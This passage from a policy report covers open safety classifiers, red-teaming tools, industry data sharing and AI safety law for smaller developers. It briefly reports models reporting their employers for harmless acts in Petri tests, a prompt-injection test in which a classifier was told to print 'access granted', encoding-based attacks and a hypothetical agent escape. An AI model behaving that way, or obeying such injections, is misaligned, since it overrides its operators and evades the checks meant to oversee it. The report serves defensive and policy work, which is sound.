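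A company using gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral writes its own policy and supplies it with each request. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Few other companies would need that category, and the forum can change its definition of cheating by editing the policy text, whereas a fixed classifier would need retraining.

The drawback is that the company has to think of everything it wants to prohibit. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another classifier of this type, warns that the model may label a risk safe if the current policy doesn't cover it. If a small company forgets to write a rule about self-harm, the classifier may not flag self-harm content, and the company could wrongly conclude that there isn't any. It would be sensible to start from a published list of harms, such as Llama Guard's, and then delete or rewrite the entries that don't fit.

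Adding rules also means running more checks or accepting more mistakes. Shieldstral answers one question at a time, so ten questions require ten checks on every message. gpt-oss-safeguard can apply several policies at once, but it is less accurate that way. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version got every policy right for only 46.3 per cent of the test items and the smaller one for 43.6 per cent. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released, did so for 52.2 per cent.

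| Classifier | Rules | Size (parameters) | Licence | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Company writes them | 20 or 120 billion | Apache 2.0 | Smaller version: one graphics card with 16 GB of memory |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 fixed categories | 12 billion | Meta's own | One graphics card, of unstated size |
| ShieldGemma | Four harms, with the policy text in the prompt | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Google's own | Depends on the version |
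| Shieldstral | Company writes them | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | One graphics card with 16 GB of memory |

The hardware figure for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from its documentation, as quoted by TechInformed, and the figure for Shieldstral comes from Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Llama Guard 4 probably needs a GPU with more memory, because Meta distributes it at two bytes per parameter and the parameters alone take up about 24 GB unless the user compresses them.

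Google's *ShieldGemma* is available only in English and covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A separate model, ShieldGemma 2, checks images. Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 handle text and images, while gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets a company use, alter and sell the software with few conditions. Meta's licence sets more conditions. A company that builds Llama Guard into its product must display the words "Built with Llama", and needs Meta's permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. Hardly any smaller provider will reach that number, but a naming rule could affect many of them. If a start-up trains its own model on Llama Guard's labels and then releases it, the model's name must begin with "Llama". Google also requires users to accept its terms before they can download ShieldGemma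 2, according to the *ShieldGemma 2 model card*.

Shieldstral's licence is free, but running the model costs money. Mistral offers no hosted version, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so a company has to buy or rent a graphics card and have someone who can keep the model running.

### How well the classifiers work

Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with ten other open classifiers on 16 public collections of test material. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier catches):

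F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard tied for first place on text, with an average of 84.9 per cent. On a separate test of unfamiliar, narrowly defined policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 per cent and Shieldstral 91.3. Mistral was testing its own product and chose the tests, so its overall ranking deserves some caution. The detailed results are more convincing, because they include some that are bad for Shieldstral. These are the F1 scores for spotting harmful requests in different languages, in per cent:

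| Classifier | English | Spanish | Arabic | Indonesian | Languages not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 91.4 | 86.8 | 77.9 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 87.7 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 33.0 |

Shieldstral does best in English and worst in Indonesian, which is not among the 12 languages listed in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*. It does much better at checking answers than requests, scoring 94.1 per cent in Indonesian and 88.5 per cent in the languages not listed separately. A company with Indonesian users should therefore check the chatbot's answers and not rely on filtering requests.

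The low scores for Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma may partly reflect different definitions of harm. If the people who labelled a test counted an insult as harmful and the classifier's developer did not, the classifier loses points for applying its developer's definition. Meta gives this as its reason for not comparing Llama Guard 4 with competitors. A smaller provider can avoid the problem by labelling a few hundred of its own conversations and testing each classifier on them.

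Meta publishes detection and false-alarm rates for its classifier, Llama Guard 4. In English, it caught 69 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, including French, German and Hindi, it caught 43 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent.

Calvi and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for Shieldstral, but it can be estimated from one of their tests. Shieldstral caught 85.7 per cent of the violations in that test, and 92 per cent of its alarms were correct. About 62 per cent of the items were violations, which implies that it wrongly flagged 12 or 13 per cent of the rest. The test was deliberately hard. For instance, Shieldstral might have to decide whether a description of a kidnapping contained physical violence, with "yes" counted as a mistake. Everyday traffic would contain fewer such cases, so the false-alarm rate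 in use should be lower.

OpenAI reports F1 scores for the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard on two public tests. Both versions scored 82.9 per cent on the first test, and on the second the smaller version scored 79.9 per cent and the larger 79.3. A company that can afford only one modest graphics card may therefore lose little by choosing the smaller model. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. A small company is unlikely to have that many examples.

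OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, but did not test how well it classifies content in different languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller version answered about 82 per cent of the questions correctly in Spanish and 53 per cent in Yoruba. A model that is weaker in a language will probably also misclassify more messages in it.

Attackers can try to fool the classifier as well as the chatbot. In one test, a user message told the model to print "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the general model it was built from. OpenAI considers this kind of weakness less important in a tool that companies use internally. However, the messages the tool checks come from outside, and some senders will know they are being filtered. OpenAI ran the test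 in a chat setting, so it doesn't show how often such a trick would work during classification.

All these figures come from companies testing their own products. An outside tester could help buyers most by reporting detection and false-alarm rates for each language, because a single F1 score doesn't show how a classifier would behave on real traffic.

### One harmful request in a thousand

Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

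| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Let through | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 per cent, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags a very small share of harmless requests, but there are so many of them that they produce most of the alarms.

Test scores can hide this because developers usually test classifiers on collections with a large share of harmful items. The same classifier would have an F1 score of 94 per cent if half the items were harmful, but only 15 per cent on the company's real traffic.

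Llama Guard 4 would do worse if its English rates carried over to this traffic, catching 69 harmful items a day and wrongly flagging nearly 11,000, so about one alarm in 160 would be correct. The rates may not carry over, since Meta's test material could be harder to judge than ordinary conversation. A company should measure them on its own traffic before relying on the alarms.

A large developer can pay people to review the alarms. At one minute each, 1,089 alarms a day would take about 18 hours, more than two full-time jobs. A company without reviewers has to let the software act alone, so the consequences of an alarm should be mild. Blocking a single answer annoys a harmless user, but she can rephrase the question. Closing her account is more serious. If false alarms strike at random, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one, so a company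 that closed accounts after a single alarm would soon lose many of its most active customers.

The company could also send flagged requests to a slower, more careful classifier, much as OpenAI does. Suppose the second classifier also flags 90 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The company would then have 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so nearly half would be correct, but it would miss 19 harmful requests instead of 10. The second classifier would examine only about 1 per cent of the traffic, so even a reasoning model would be affordable.

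The company could instead raise the threshold, which suits a product where a missed request does little damage. For a chatbot that could help with a biological weapon, ten missed requests a day may already be too many, and the company would need to accept more false alarms or keep knowledge about such weapons out of the model.

### Software for testing models

Developers and government institutes have released free software for testing whether filters work. It attacks a model automatically and scores the results.

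| Tool | What it automates | What the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Garak (Nvidia) | Sends a library of known attacks and marks the answers | Which attacks matter for the product |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Rewrites harmful requests, for example by translating or encoding them, and can keep up an attack over several messages | What the attacker is after, and what counts as success |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | Runs a test in the same way on different models and keeps the records | Which questions to ask and how to score them |
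| Petri (Anthropic) | Uses one model to play a user in an invented situation and another to grade how the tested model behaved | Which situations to try, and whether the grades make sense |

Garak is the easiest to start with because it comes with the attacks. A start-up can run it overnight and learn which known attacks still work on its model. A good result is harder to interpret, because the model's training may have included these public attacks and new ones could still succeed.

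PyRIT imitates a human attacker more closely because it can change its approach when the model refuses, but someone still has to give it a worthwhile goal. A bank, for example, would want to know whether its chatbot can reveal another customer's balance, and no general library contains that test. With Inspect, the bank could write the test once and rerun it whenever it changed models.

Petri is meant to find behaviour that a list of forbidden questions would miss, such as deceiving the user. When Anthropic released Petri in 2025, the company described models that tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. An automatic grader can count such cases, but people have to decide whether the behaviour is a fault and whether the model would do the same outside an invented situation.

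All four tools depend on automatic scoring to some extent, and the scorer can make the same kinds of mistakes as a safety classifier. A company should have a person read a sample of the answers marked safe as well as those marked harmful.

It also has to decide how much testing is enough. If 300 independent attempts at an attack all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate may be good enough for a chatbot that recommends recipes, but at that rate an attacker who can send thousands of requests will succeed within minutes.

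### Shared fingerprints and warnings

Downloading a tool or model isn't enough for some safety work, because the useful information keeps changing or staff need somewhere to review it. In February 2025, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit with $27 million. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that ROOST aims to build open-source consoles for moderators, policy templates and test data, so that smaller platforms don't each have to make their own. A policy template would be especially useful to a small company that has left out an important rule, such as one on self-harm. ROOST also helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard and write its documentation, and it runs a community where users of such models compare results.

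Technology companies have the most experience of sharing safety data in their work against child sexual abuse material. Many use hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images already identified as abuse. A company checks the hash of each uploaded image against a shared list, so nobody has to share the images themselves. The Tech Coalition, an industry body with 60 members, helps companies license PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing software. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* found that 37 of the 57 members that answered its survey used PhotoDNA.

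Hash matching finds only images that someone has seen before. An image generator can produce new ones without limit, so a company needs a classifier or a human reviewer to recognise them.

The Tech Coalition also runs Lantern, through which companies warn each other about offenders who move between platforms. A company that finds abuse can share a signal, such as a web address, a hash or account details. The other companies investigate before they act. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material and appeared to be arranging payments. The payments company Block then found 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service, and Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. Without Meta's information, the payments would have been hard to recognise as related to abuse.

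The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* says members shared 983,602 signals during the year, including 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes and 6,941 pieces of account information. The remaining 32,729 were keywords and prompts for generative AI. An AI developer can use such prompts to improve its own filters, so sharing them is close to sharing jailbreaks, on a subject where companies agree about what to prohibit.

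The number of signals doesn't measure how much abuse Lantern prevented. Members' reports of what they did with the signals are a better indication, and the reported figures changed considerably from those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| Action linked to Lantern signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Against accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Against web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
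| Against pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Actions against accounts fell by 69 per cent, although more companies were taking part. The Tech Coalition points to changing patterns of abuse and says that the 2025 figures are minimums, because members report their results voluntarily. The totals therefore can't show whether Lantern became less effective. A few large cases in 2024 or a change in what one big member reported could explain the difference.

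Many companies received more than they gave, even against a crime that every member wants to stop. Of the 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025, 15 had shared signals that year, up from eight in 2024. Eight of the 31, including large firms such as Adobe and Zoom, were not yet contributing regularly in any way.

Companies must pass a detailed application process and sign a legal agreement to join Lantern. Those that can't join may still get guidance, expert advice and access to PhotoDNA through Pathways, the Tech Coalition's free programme for non-members. Six participants, including the image-model developer Stability AI, became full members of the Tech Coalition in 2025. Few exchanges for AI developers have a comparable preparatory stage.

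Once admitted to Lantern, a small company also needs staff to investigate the signals. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, found that it could help smaller companies decide which accounts to examine first, but only if they had dedicated staff. Signals lose context as they pass between companies, and BSR warned that a mistaken signal could lead several platforms to shut out the same innocent person. A company without staff to check signals would do better to start with hash matching, where a match points to a specific image that someone has already reviewed.

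## Laws and codes that require developers to publish or cooperate

A small company can download a safety classifier only because another developer chose to release it, and that developer may not release the next one. A law can remove some of this choice by requiring developers to publish their safety practices or disclose them to a regulator. The European Union and several American states have done both. But to get developers to share with each other, governments have so far relied mainly on voluntary pledges.

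### Who falls under the EU safety chapter

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the highest capabilities. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

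Computing power decides most cases. CSET (2025) gives the current thresholds as 10²³ operations in training for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation at

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the higher threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

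Most smaller providers therefore have no duties under the safety chapter, even if they have signed the Code. A company that adapts an open-weight model is usually even further from the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A company above the threshold can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements another way. CSET writes that regulators will presume a signatory complies with the Act, but the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

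The European Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 companies in April 2026 to 21 by September, not counting xAI, which was listed both times for the safety chapter alone. Eight companies had left the list, including Lawise, Accexible and Humane Technology, and one had joined. The list doesn't include reasons for these changes. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, or they may never have offered a general-purpose model. Several smaller developers remain, including Aleph Alpha, Pleias and Black Forest Labs.

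### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks each signatory to submit a safety framework and a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The model report explains why the company considers a particular model safe enough to release.

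| Material | What the AI Office receives | What the signatory must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of the company's approving it | A summary, if systemic risk makes one necessary |
| Model report | The full text by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report | A summary on the same condition, with high-level descriptions of results and mitigations |
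| Detailed descriptions of tests and safety mitigations | On request | Nothing |
| Serious incidents | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

Signatories can redact a model report for the AI Office only where national security law requires it. The report must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and include all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also covers new mitigations planned for later versions. Engineers at other companies could learn a great deal from such a report about how to copy a safeguard, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect it.

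The public summary is much less detailed. A signatory must publish one only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information. If the new model is no riskier than an earlier one that has passed a full assessment, the company need not publish a summary of the model report. CSET criticises these conditions because they greatly reduce outside scrutiny. They also limit what competitors can learn, because a high-level description will rarely include a filter's error rates.

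Other developers may learn more from outside evaluators. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. An evaluator who discovers that a safeguard fails against a certain kind of attack can therefore warn every other developer after about six weeks, though the Code allows a longer delay if publication would materially increase the risk.

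### Cooperation without a duty to share

The Code addresses sharing between developers most directly in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a text's aims and creates no duties. In it, signatories acknowledge that sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure could save them effort, and that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information about risks and mitigations. None of the ten commitments that follow requires a signatory to give a mitigation to another developer. The commitment on safety mitigations mentions offering tools to others only as one example of what a company might do.

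Some of the Code's commitments give signatories a reason to learn about incidents at other companies. A signatory must update its model report if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds, and a serious incident or near miss at another company with a similar model can be such a reason. For example, if one developer's agents escape from a test environment, a second developer with a comparable model may have to reconsider its own assessment, which it can do only if it hears about the escape. Signatories must search incident databases and news reports for this sort of information, but the Code gives them no right to see each other's incident reports.

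The Code's definitions can also turn common practice into an expectation. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk. Signatories must keep their frameworks and model evaluations at the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, and must be able to justify their choice of a particular practice to the AI Office.

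Anthropic, for example, uses a probe to decide which conversations need a closer look. If most large developers adopted something similar, a signatory with a cruder filter would find it harder to convince the AI Office that its mitigation was appropriate, so one developer's invention would become close to a requirement for the others. Under one recital, cheaper methods with equal or better results should also be considered for wider adoption, which should matter most to companies with little money.

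This works only if signatories know what the others do. Only the AI Office receives all the full reports, and a company that reads just the summaries may not notice that expectations have risen. Smaller providers also have no say in what counts as best practice, because the definition refers only to companies with systemic-risk models. A method that needs a hundred engineers would still meet the definition if the largest developers settled on it.

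### Easier terms for smaller signatories

A small company can still train a model above the threshold. The start-up described earlier, with €15 million in turnover and €900 million in the bank, could afford the computing and would count as an SME. The Code makes some allowances for SMEs and small mid-caps.

| Subject | Usual arrangement | SME or small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
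| Oversight of risk management | A board committee or an independent body | One board member may have the main responsibility |
| Checks on risk management | An audit function, with outside help as appropriate | The board reviews the work periodically |
| Outside evaluation and monitoring | The company arranges both | The same duties, but the company can ask the AI Office for support |

These concessions reduce paperwork and management posts more than technical work. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, done by people with a doctorate, three years of relevant experience or something equivalent. Every signatory has to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A single team that spent 20 business days on each in turn would need 16 weeks, while a large developer can run four teams at once.

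The AI Office "may provide support or resources", so a small signatory can't count on getting any. But this is the only place in the Code where practical knowledge could directly reach a smaller company. Staff who have read the largest developers' reports could tell the company which kinds of test are worth its limited time, as long as they kept those developers' secrets.

Two exemptions that don't depend on company size could save a smaller developer more. A model is exempt from the security commitment, which protects parameters against theft, if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, which a thief could download instead. A company also doesn't have to hire outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the company must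 have no reason to expect new dangers from it.

The reference model can be another developer's, but the company then needs all the information required to assess that model fully, including its parameters. A firm building on an open-weight model can download the parameters, but it would also need to know a good deal about how the original developer trained and protected the model. If the original developer shared this documentation with the companies building on its model, each of them could avoid an outside evaluation.

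### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, whose purpose is to make sure companies apply the Code consistently. Most signatories have joined, according to the Commission, as cited in BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. Members can comment on draft guidance and discuss new research and technical developments that affect compliance.

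The Taskforce has to meet only once a year but had met four times by 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July meeting covered how to implement specific measures in the safety and copyright chapters. A small signatory that has joined the Taskforce could hear how the largest developers interpret a safety measure, even if the safety chapter does not yet apply to its own models. The Frontier Model Forum does not offer small developers this access.

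Companies outside the Taskforce get much less from it. The main document the Commission points to is a Vademecum, which contains the rules of procedure and the list of members. A non-member can find out from it who takes part, but not what the members have learned about building a filter or testing a model. The AI Office has also promised to register the meetings. A short public note after each meeting on the interpretations settled there would take little work and would not reveal any company's secrets.

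### American state laws

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the California law, takes effect a year later. Illinois also has a measure on frontier developers, SB 315. The California and New York laws both combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. They rely mainly on publication, whereas the EU Code relies mainly on reports to a regulator.

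| | EU safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations, in most cases | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | More than $500 million a year, including affiliates | More than $500 million a year |
| What large developers publish | Summaries, where necessary | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
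| Start | Duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The 400-billion-parameter model is above the European threshold but below the Californian one of 10²⁶ operations. With 15 trillion training tokens, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the Californian threshold. If the well-funded start-up trained such a model, it would become a "frontier developer" in California, but its turnover would be too low for the "large" category. It would have to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, but not a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments.

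The revenue threshold exempts young companies from writing a framework, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. Two developers with equally capable models could have very different duties because one earns more. Other companies would also learn least about the safety practices of well-funded newcomers, whose methods might suit a small team better than Google's.

It is somewhat unclear how California's law treats companies that adapt very large open-weight models. The law adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a start-up that does a little training of its own might be treated as having used the whole total. Even then, it would not have to publish a framework until its revenue passed $500 million, but it would have to publish the short report and notify California's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety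 incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

The Californian law is more useful to readers than the EU Code because large developers must publish their safety framework itself, while the Code requires only a summary, and sometimes not even that. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model parameters. It must also explain how the company takes account of standards and agreed industry best practices. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Meta did not sign the EU Code, but the Californian law requires it to publish a framework if it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

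Developers may still remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of removing it. A small company reading the framework can then at least see that something is missing.

### Voluntary pledges

Governments have also asked companies for promises. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, which 16 companies signed and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to work toward sharing information.

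METR's latest comparison, from December 2025, covers frameworks from 12 of the 20. The 12 include Nvidia, xAI and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. The eight without a framework included Mistral, MiniMax and 01.AI, but also IBM and Samsung, which have plenty of staff to write one, so a lack of resources can't be the whole explanation. Some of the eight may have published one since. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

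The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct in 2023 that asks developers, among other things, to share information responsibly and report incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the code. Companies answer the same questions on risk assessment, security, governance and several other subjects, and the OECD publishes the answers online. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. A small company can use the questionnaire as a free checklist and submit its own answers, since there is no size requirement. But participation is voluntary, and the OECD doesn't audit the answers.

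The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten companies that signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (Global News) also includes Japan among the first endorsers, but other reports list it only as a participant in the meeting.

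Seven of the ten companies are outside the Frontier Model Forum, so smaller developers have a larger part in this pledge than in the Forum's exchange. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared standards and tools. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They promise better early warnings of serious incidents and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism for cooperation.

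The repository could help smaller providers most, because results in a standard format would show them whose defences are worth studying, as Gray Swan's public tracker already does for its own benchmarks. But it would contain evaluations, not safeguards, and signatories could leave out a lot as "sensitive", since they would presumably decide what the word covers.

Developers also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators, and build ways to shut a model down. BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content, but that it would never work without regulators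 to follow it up. The Seoul record partly supports him. Ten months after the deadline, 40 per cent of the companies had not published a framework, and they had faced no consequences. However, 12 companies had published one, most of them before any law required it.

### Whether compulsion spreads good practice

Supporters of mandates can argue that a legal duty also covers companies that never volunteered, and that it stops a company from quietly withdrawing a document when it becomes inconvenient. CSET judged that the EU safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing. It thought the chapter could raise standards worldwide, because companies are unlikely to train a separate model of this size for Europe. CSET assessed the text in July 2025, before companies had applied it, so its assessment doesn't show whether their practice improved.

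Critics expect lawyers to take over writing the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own published framework. If a company's filter wrongly blocked one request in 2,000, publishing that figure in a legally binding framework could make it a promise rather than the result it would be in a research paper. A cautious lawyer would replace the figure with a sentence about "appropriate" filtering. Other companies' lawyers would do the same, and the frameworks would begin to sound alike.

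The incentive is real, but there is little direct evidence of how strongly companies respond to it. By July 2026, half a year after the Californian law took effect, several large developers had weakened their pledges to pause, as the critics would predict. But some of them tied their pauses to what competitors do, which suggests that they were more worried about falling behind than about being fined. Researchers could look for clearer evidence by checking whether numbers and named decision-makers disappeared from each company's framework after January 2026.

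Uniform text also helps small providers. If every framework answers the same questions in the same order, a safety team of three can compare seven of them in a day and notice which company has left something out. The guarded wording does more harm than the uniformity because it removes the details a team would need to build a mitigation.

Mandates seem better suited to some kinds of practice than to others. A law can easily require companies to name the person responsible for risk, state their thresholds and report incidents by a deadline, and other companies can copy all of that. Writing a law that produces a good engineering paper is much harder. No law required Anthropic to publish its papers on classifiers, and they contain far more that another developer could use than the EU Code requires a summary to include.

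Regulators could close part of this gap, since they receive details that companies won't publish. Under the Code, signatories are already expected to take account of risk information that the AI Office sends them. The AI Office could also publish combined findings from many reports, such as which types of safeguard fail most often, without naming any company. California has taken a modest step in this direction. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of serious incidents, which companies of any size will be able to read.

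## Competition law, liability and secrecy

A developer that wants to share more with its rivals than the law requires it to publish will usually consult its lawyers first. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what rivals may discuss and agree on. A warning sent to another company can also become evidence in a lawsuit, trigger a reporting deadline, or reveal information that a customer expected the sender to keep secret.

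### How the law treats talk between competitors

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

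An exchange of information can create liability under competition law in two ways. It may be evidence of a secret agreement on prices or output, or it may itself harm competition enough to fail the rule of reason. Courts consider how concentrated the market is and whether the information is current, detailed and useful for predicting a rival's next move. Few companies sell frontier models, so an exchange among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum invites more scrutiny than one among sixty small software firms.

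In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, known as the horizontal guidelines, treat some exchanges of information as restrictions by object, so the Commission doesn't have to prove any effect on competition. Examples include exchanges about future prices, production capacity, and future product characteristics that matter to consumers.

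Under EU law, a company can break competition rules just by receiving commercially sensitive information from a rival. If a rival emails its launch plans and the recipient stays in the market without objecting, the law presumes that the recipient took the plans into account. The recipient can protect itself by objecting at once or telling the competition authority. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) only if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market.

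Under both systems, much depends on how much freedom each company keeps. A company that is told about a jailbreak can still decide how to respond. If it agrees to a minimum safeguard, it gives up some control over its product, and if it agrees to delay a release, it gives up control over when customers can buy it.

### Sharing a jailbreak and its fix

If company A sends company B the prompts for the security-drill jailbreak described earlier and explains its fix, B still decides alone whether to test the prompts, what to change and when to release its next model. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to show any harm to competition.

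Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis of US law, likewise finds that AI safety work resembles ordinary cybersecurity sharing when it involves threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports or defensive techniques. It sees greater antitrust risk in discussions of model capabilities, training investment and release timing. A message about a jailbreak can easily touch on these subjects.

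| Detail in A's message | How B's safety team could use it | Competition risk |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts and their variants | To test its own models | Low |
| How A changed its filter, with error rates | To build a similar repair | Low |
| What the filter costs A per request | To budget for its own filter | Moderate, because it reveals part of A's costs |
| What A's unreleased model can do | To prepare for the same ability | High, because it describes a future product |
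| A's new launch date, after a delay for the repair | Hardly at all | High |

These ratings apply general principles, since no court seems to have ruled on such a message. For the unreleased model, the Forum's limits on how members use what they receive reduce the risk, but an intermediary could reduce it further. The intermediary's staff could tell all members that some frontier model now has a particular dangerous capability, without saying whose model it is or when it will go on sale.

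### Agreeing on a minimum safeguard

Suppose six developers privately negotiate a binding rule to run a second, more careful classifier on every conversation about biological weapons. Competition law is fairly lenient towards technical standards because they often make products safer or more compatible. Under the EU guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can get access to the standard on fair terms. The developers' rule would fail most of these conditions. It wouldn't automatically be illegal, but they would have to justify it.

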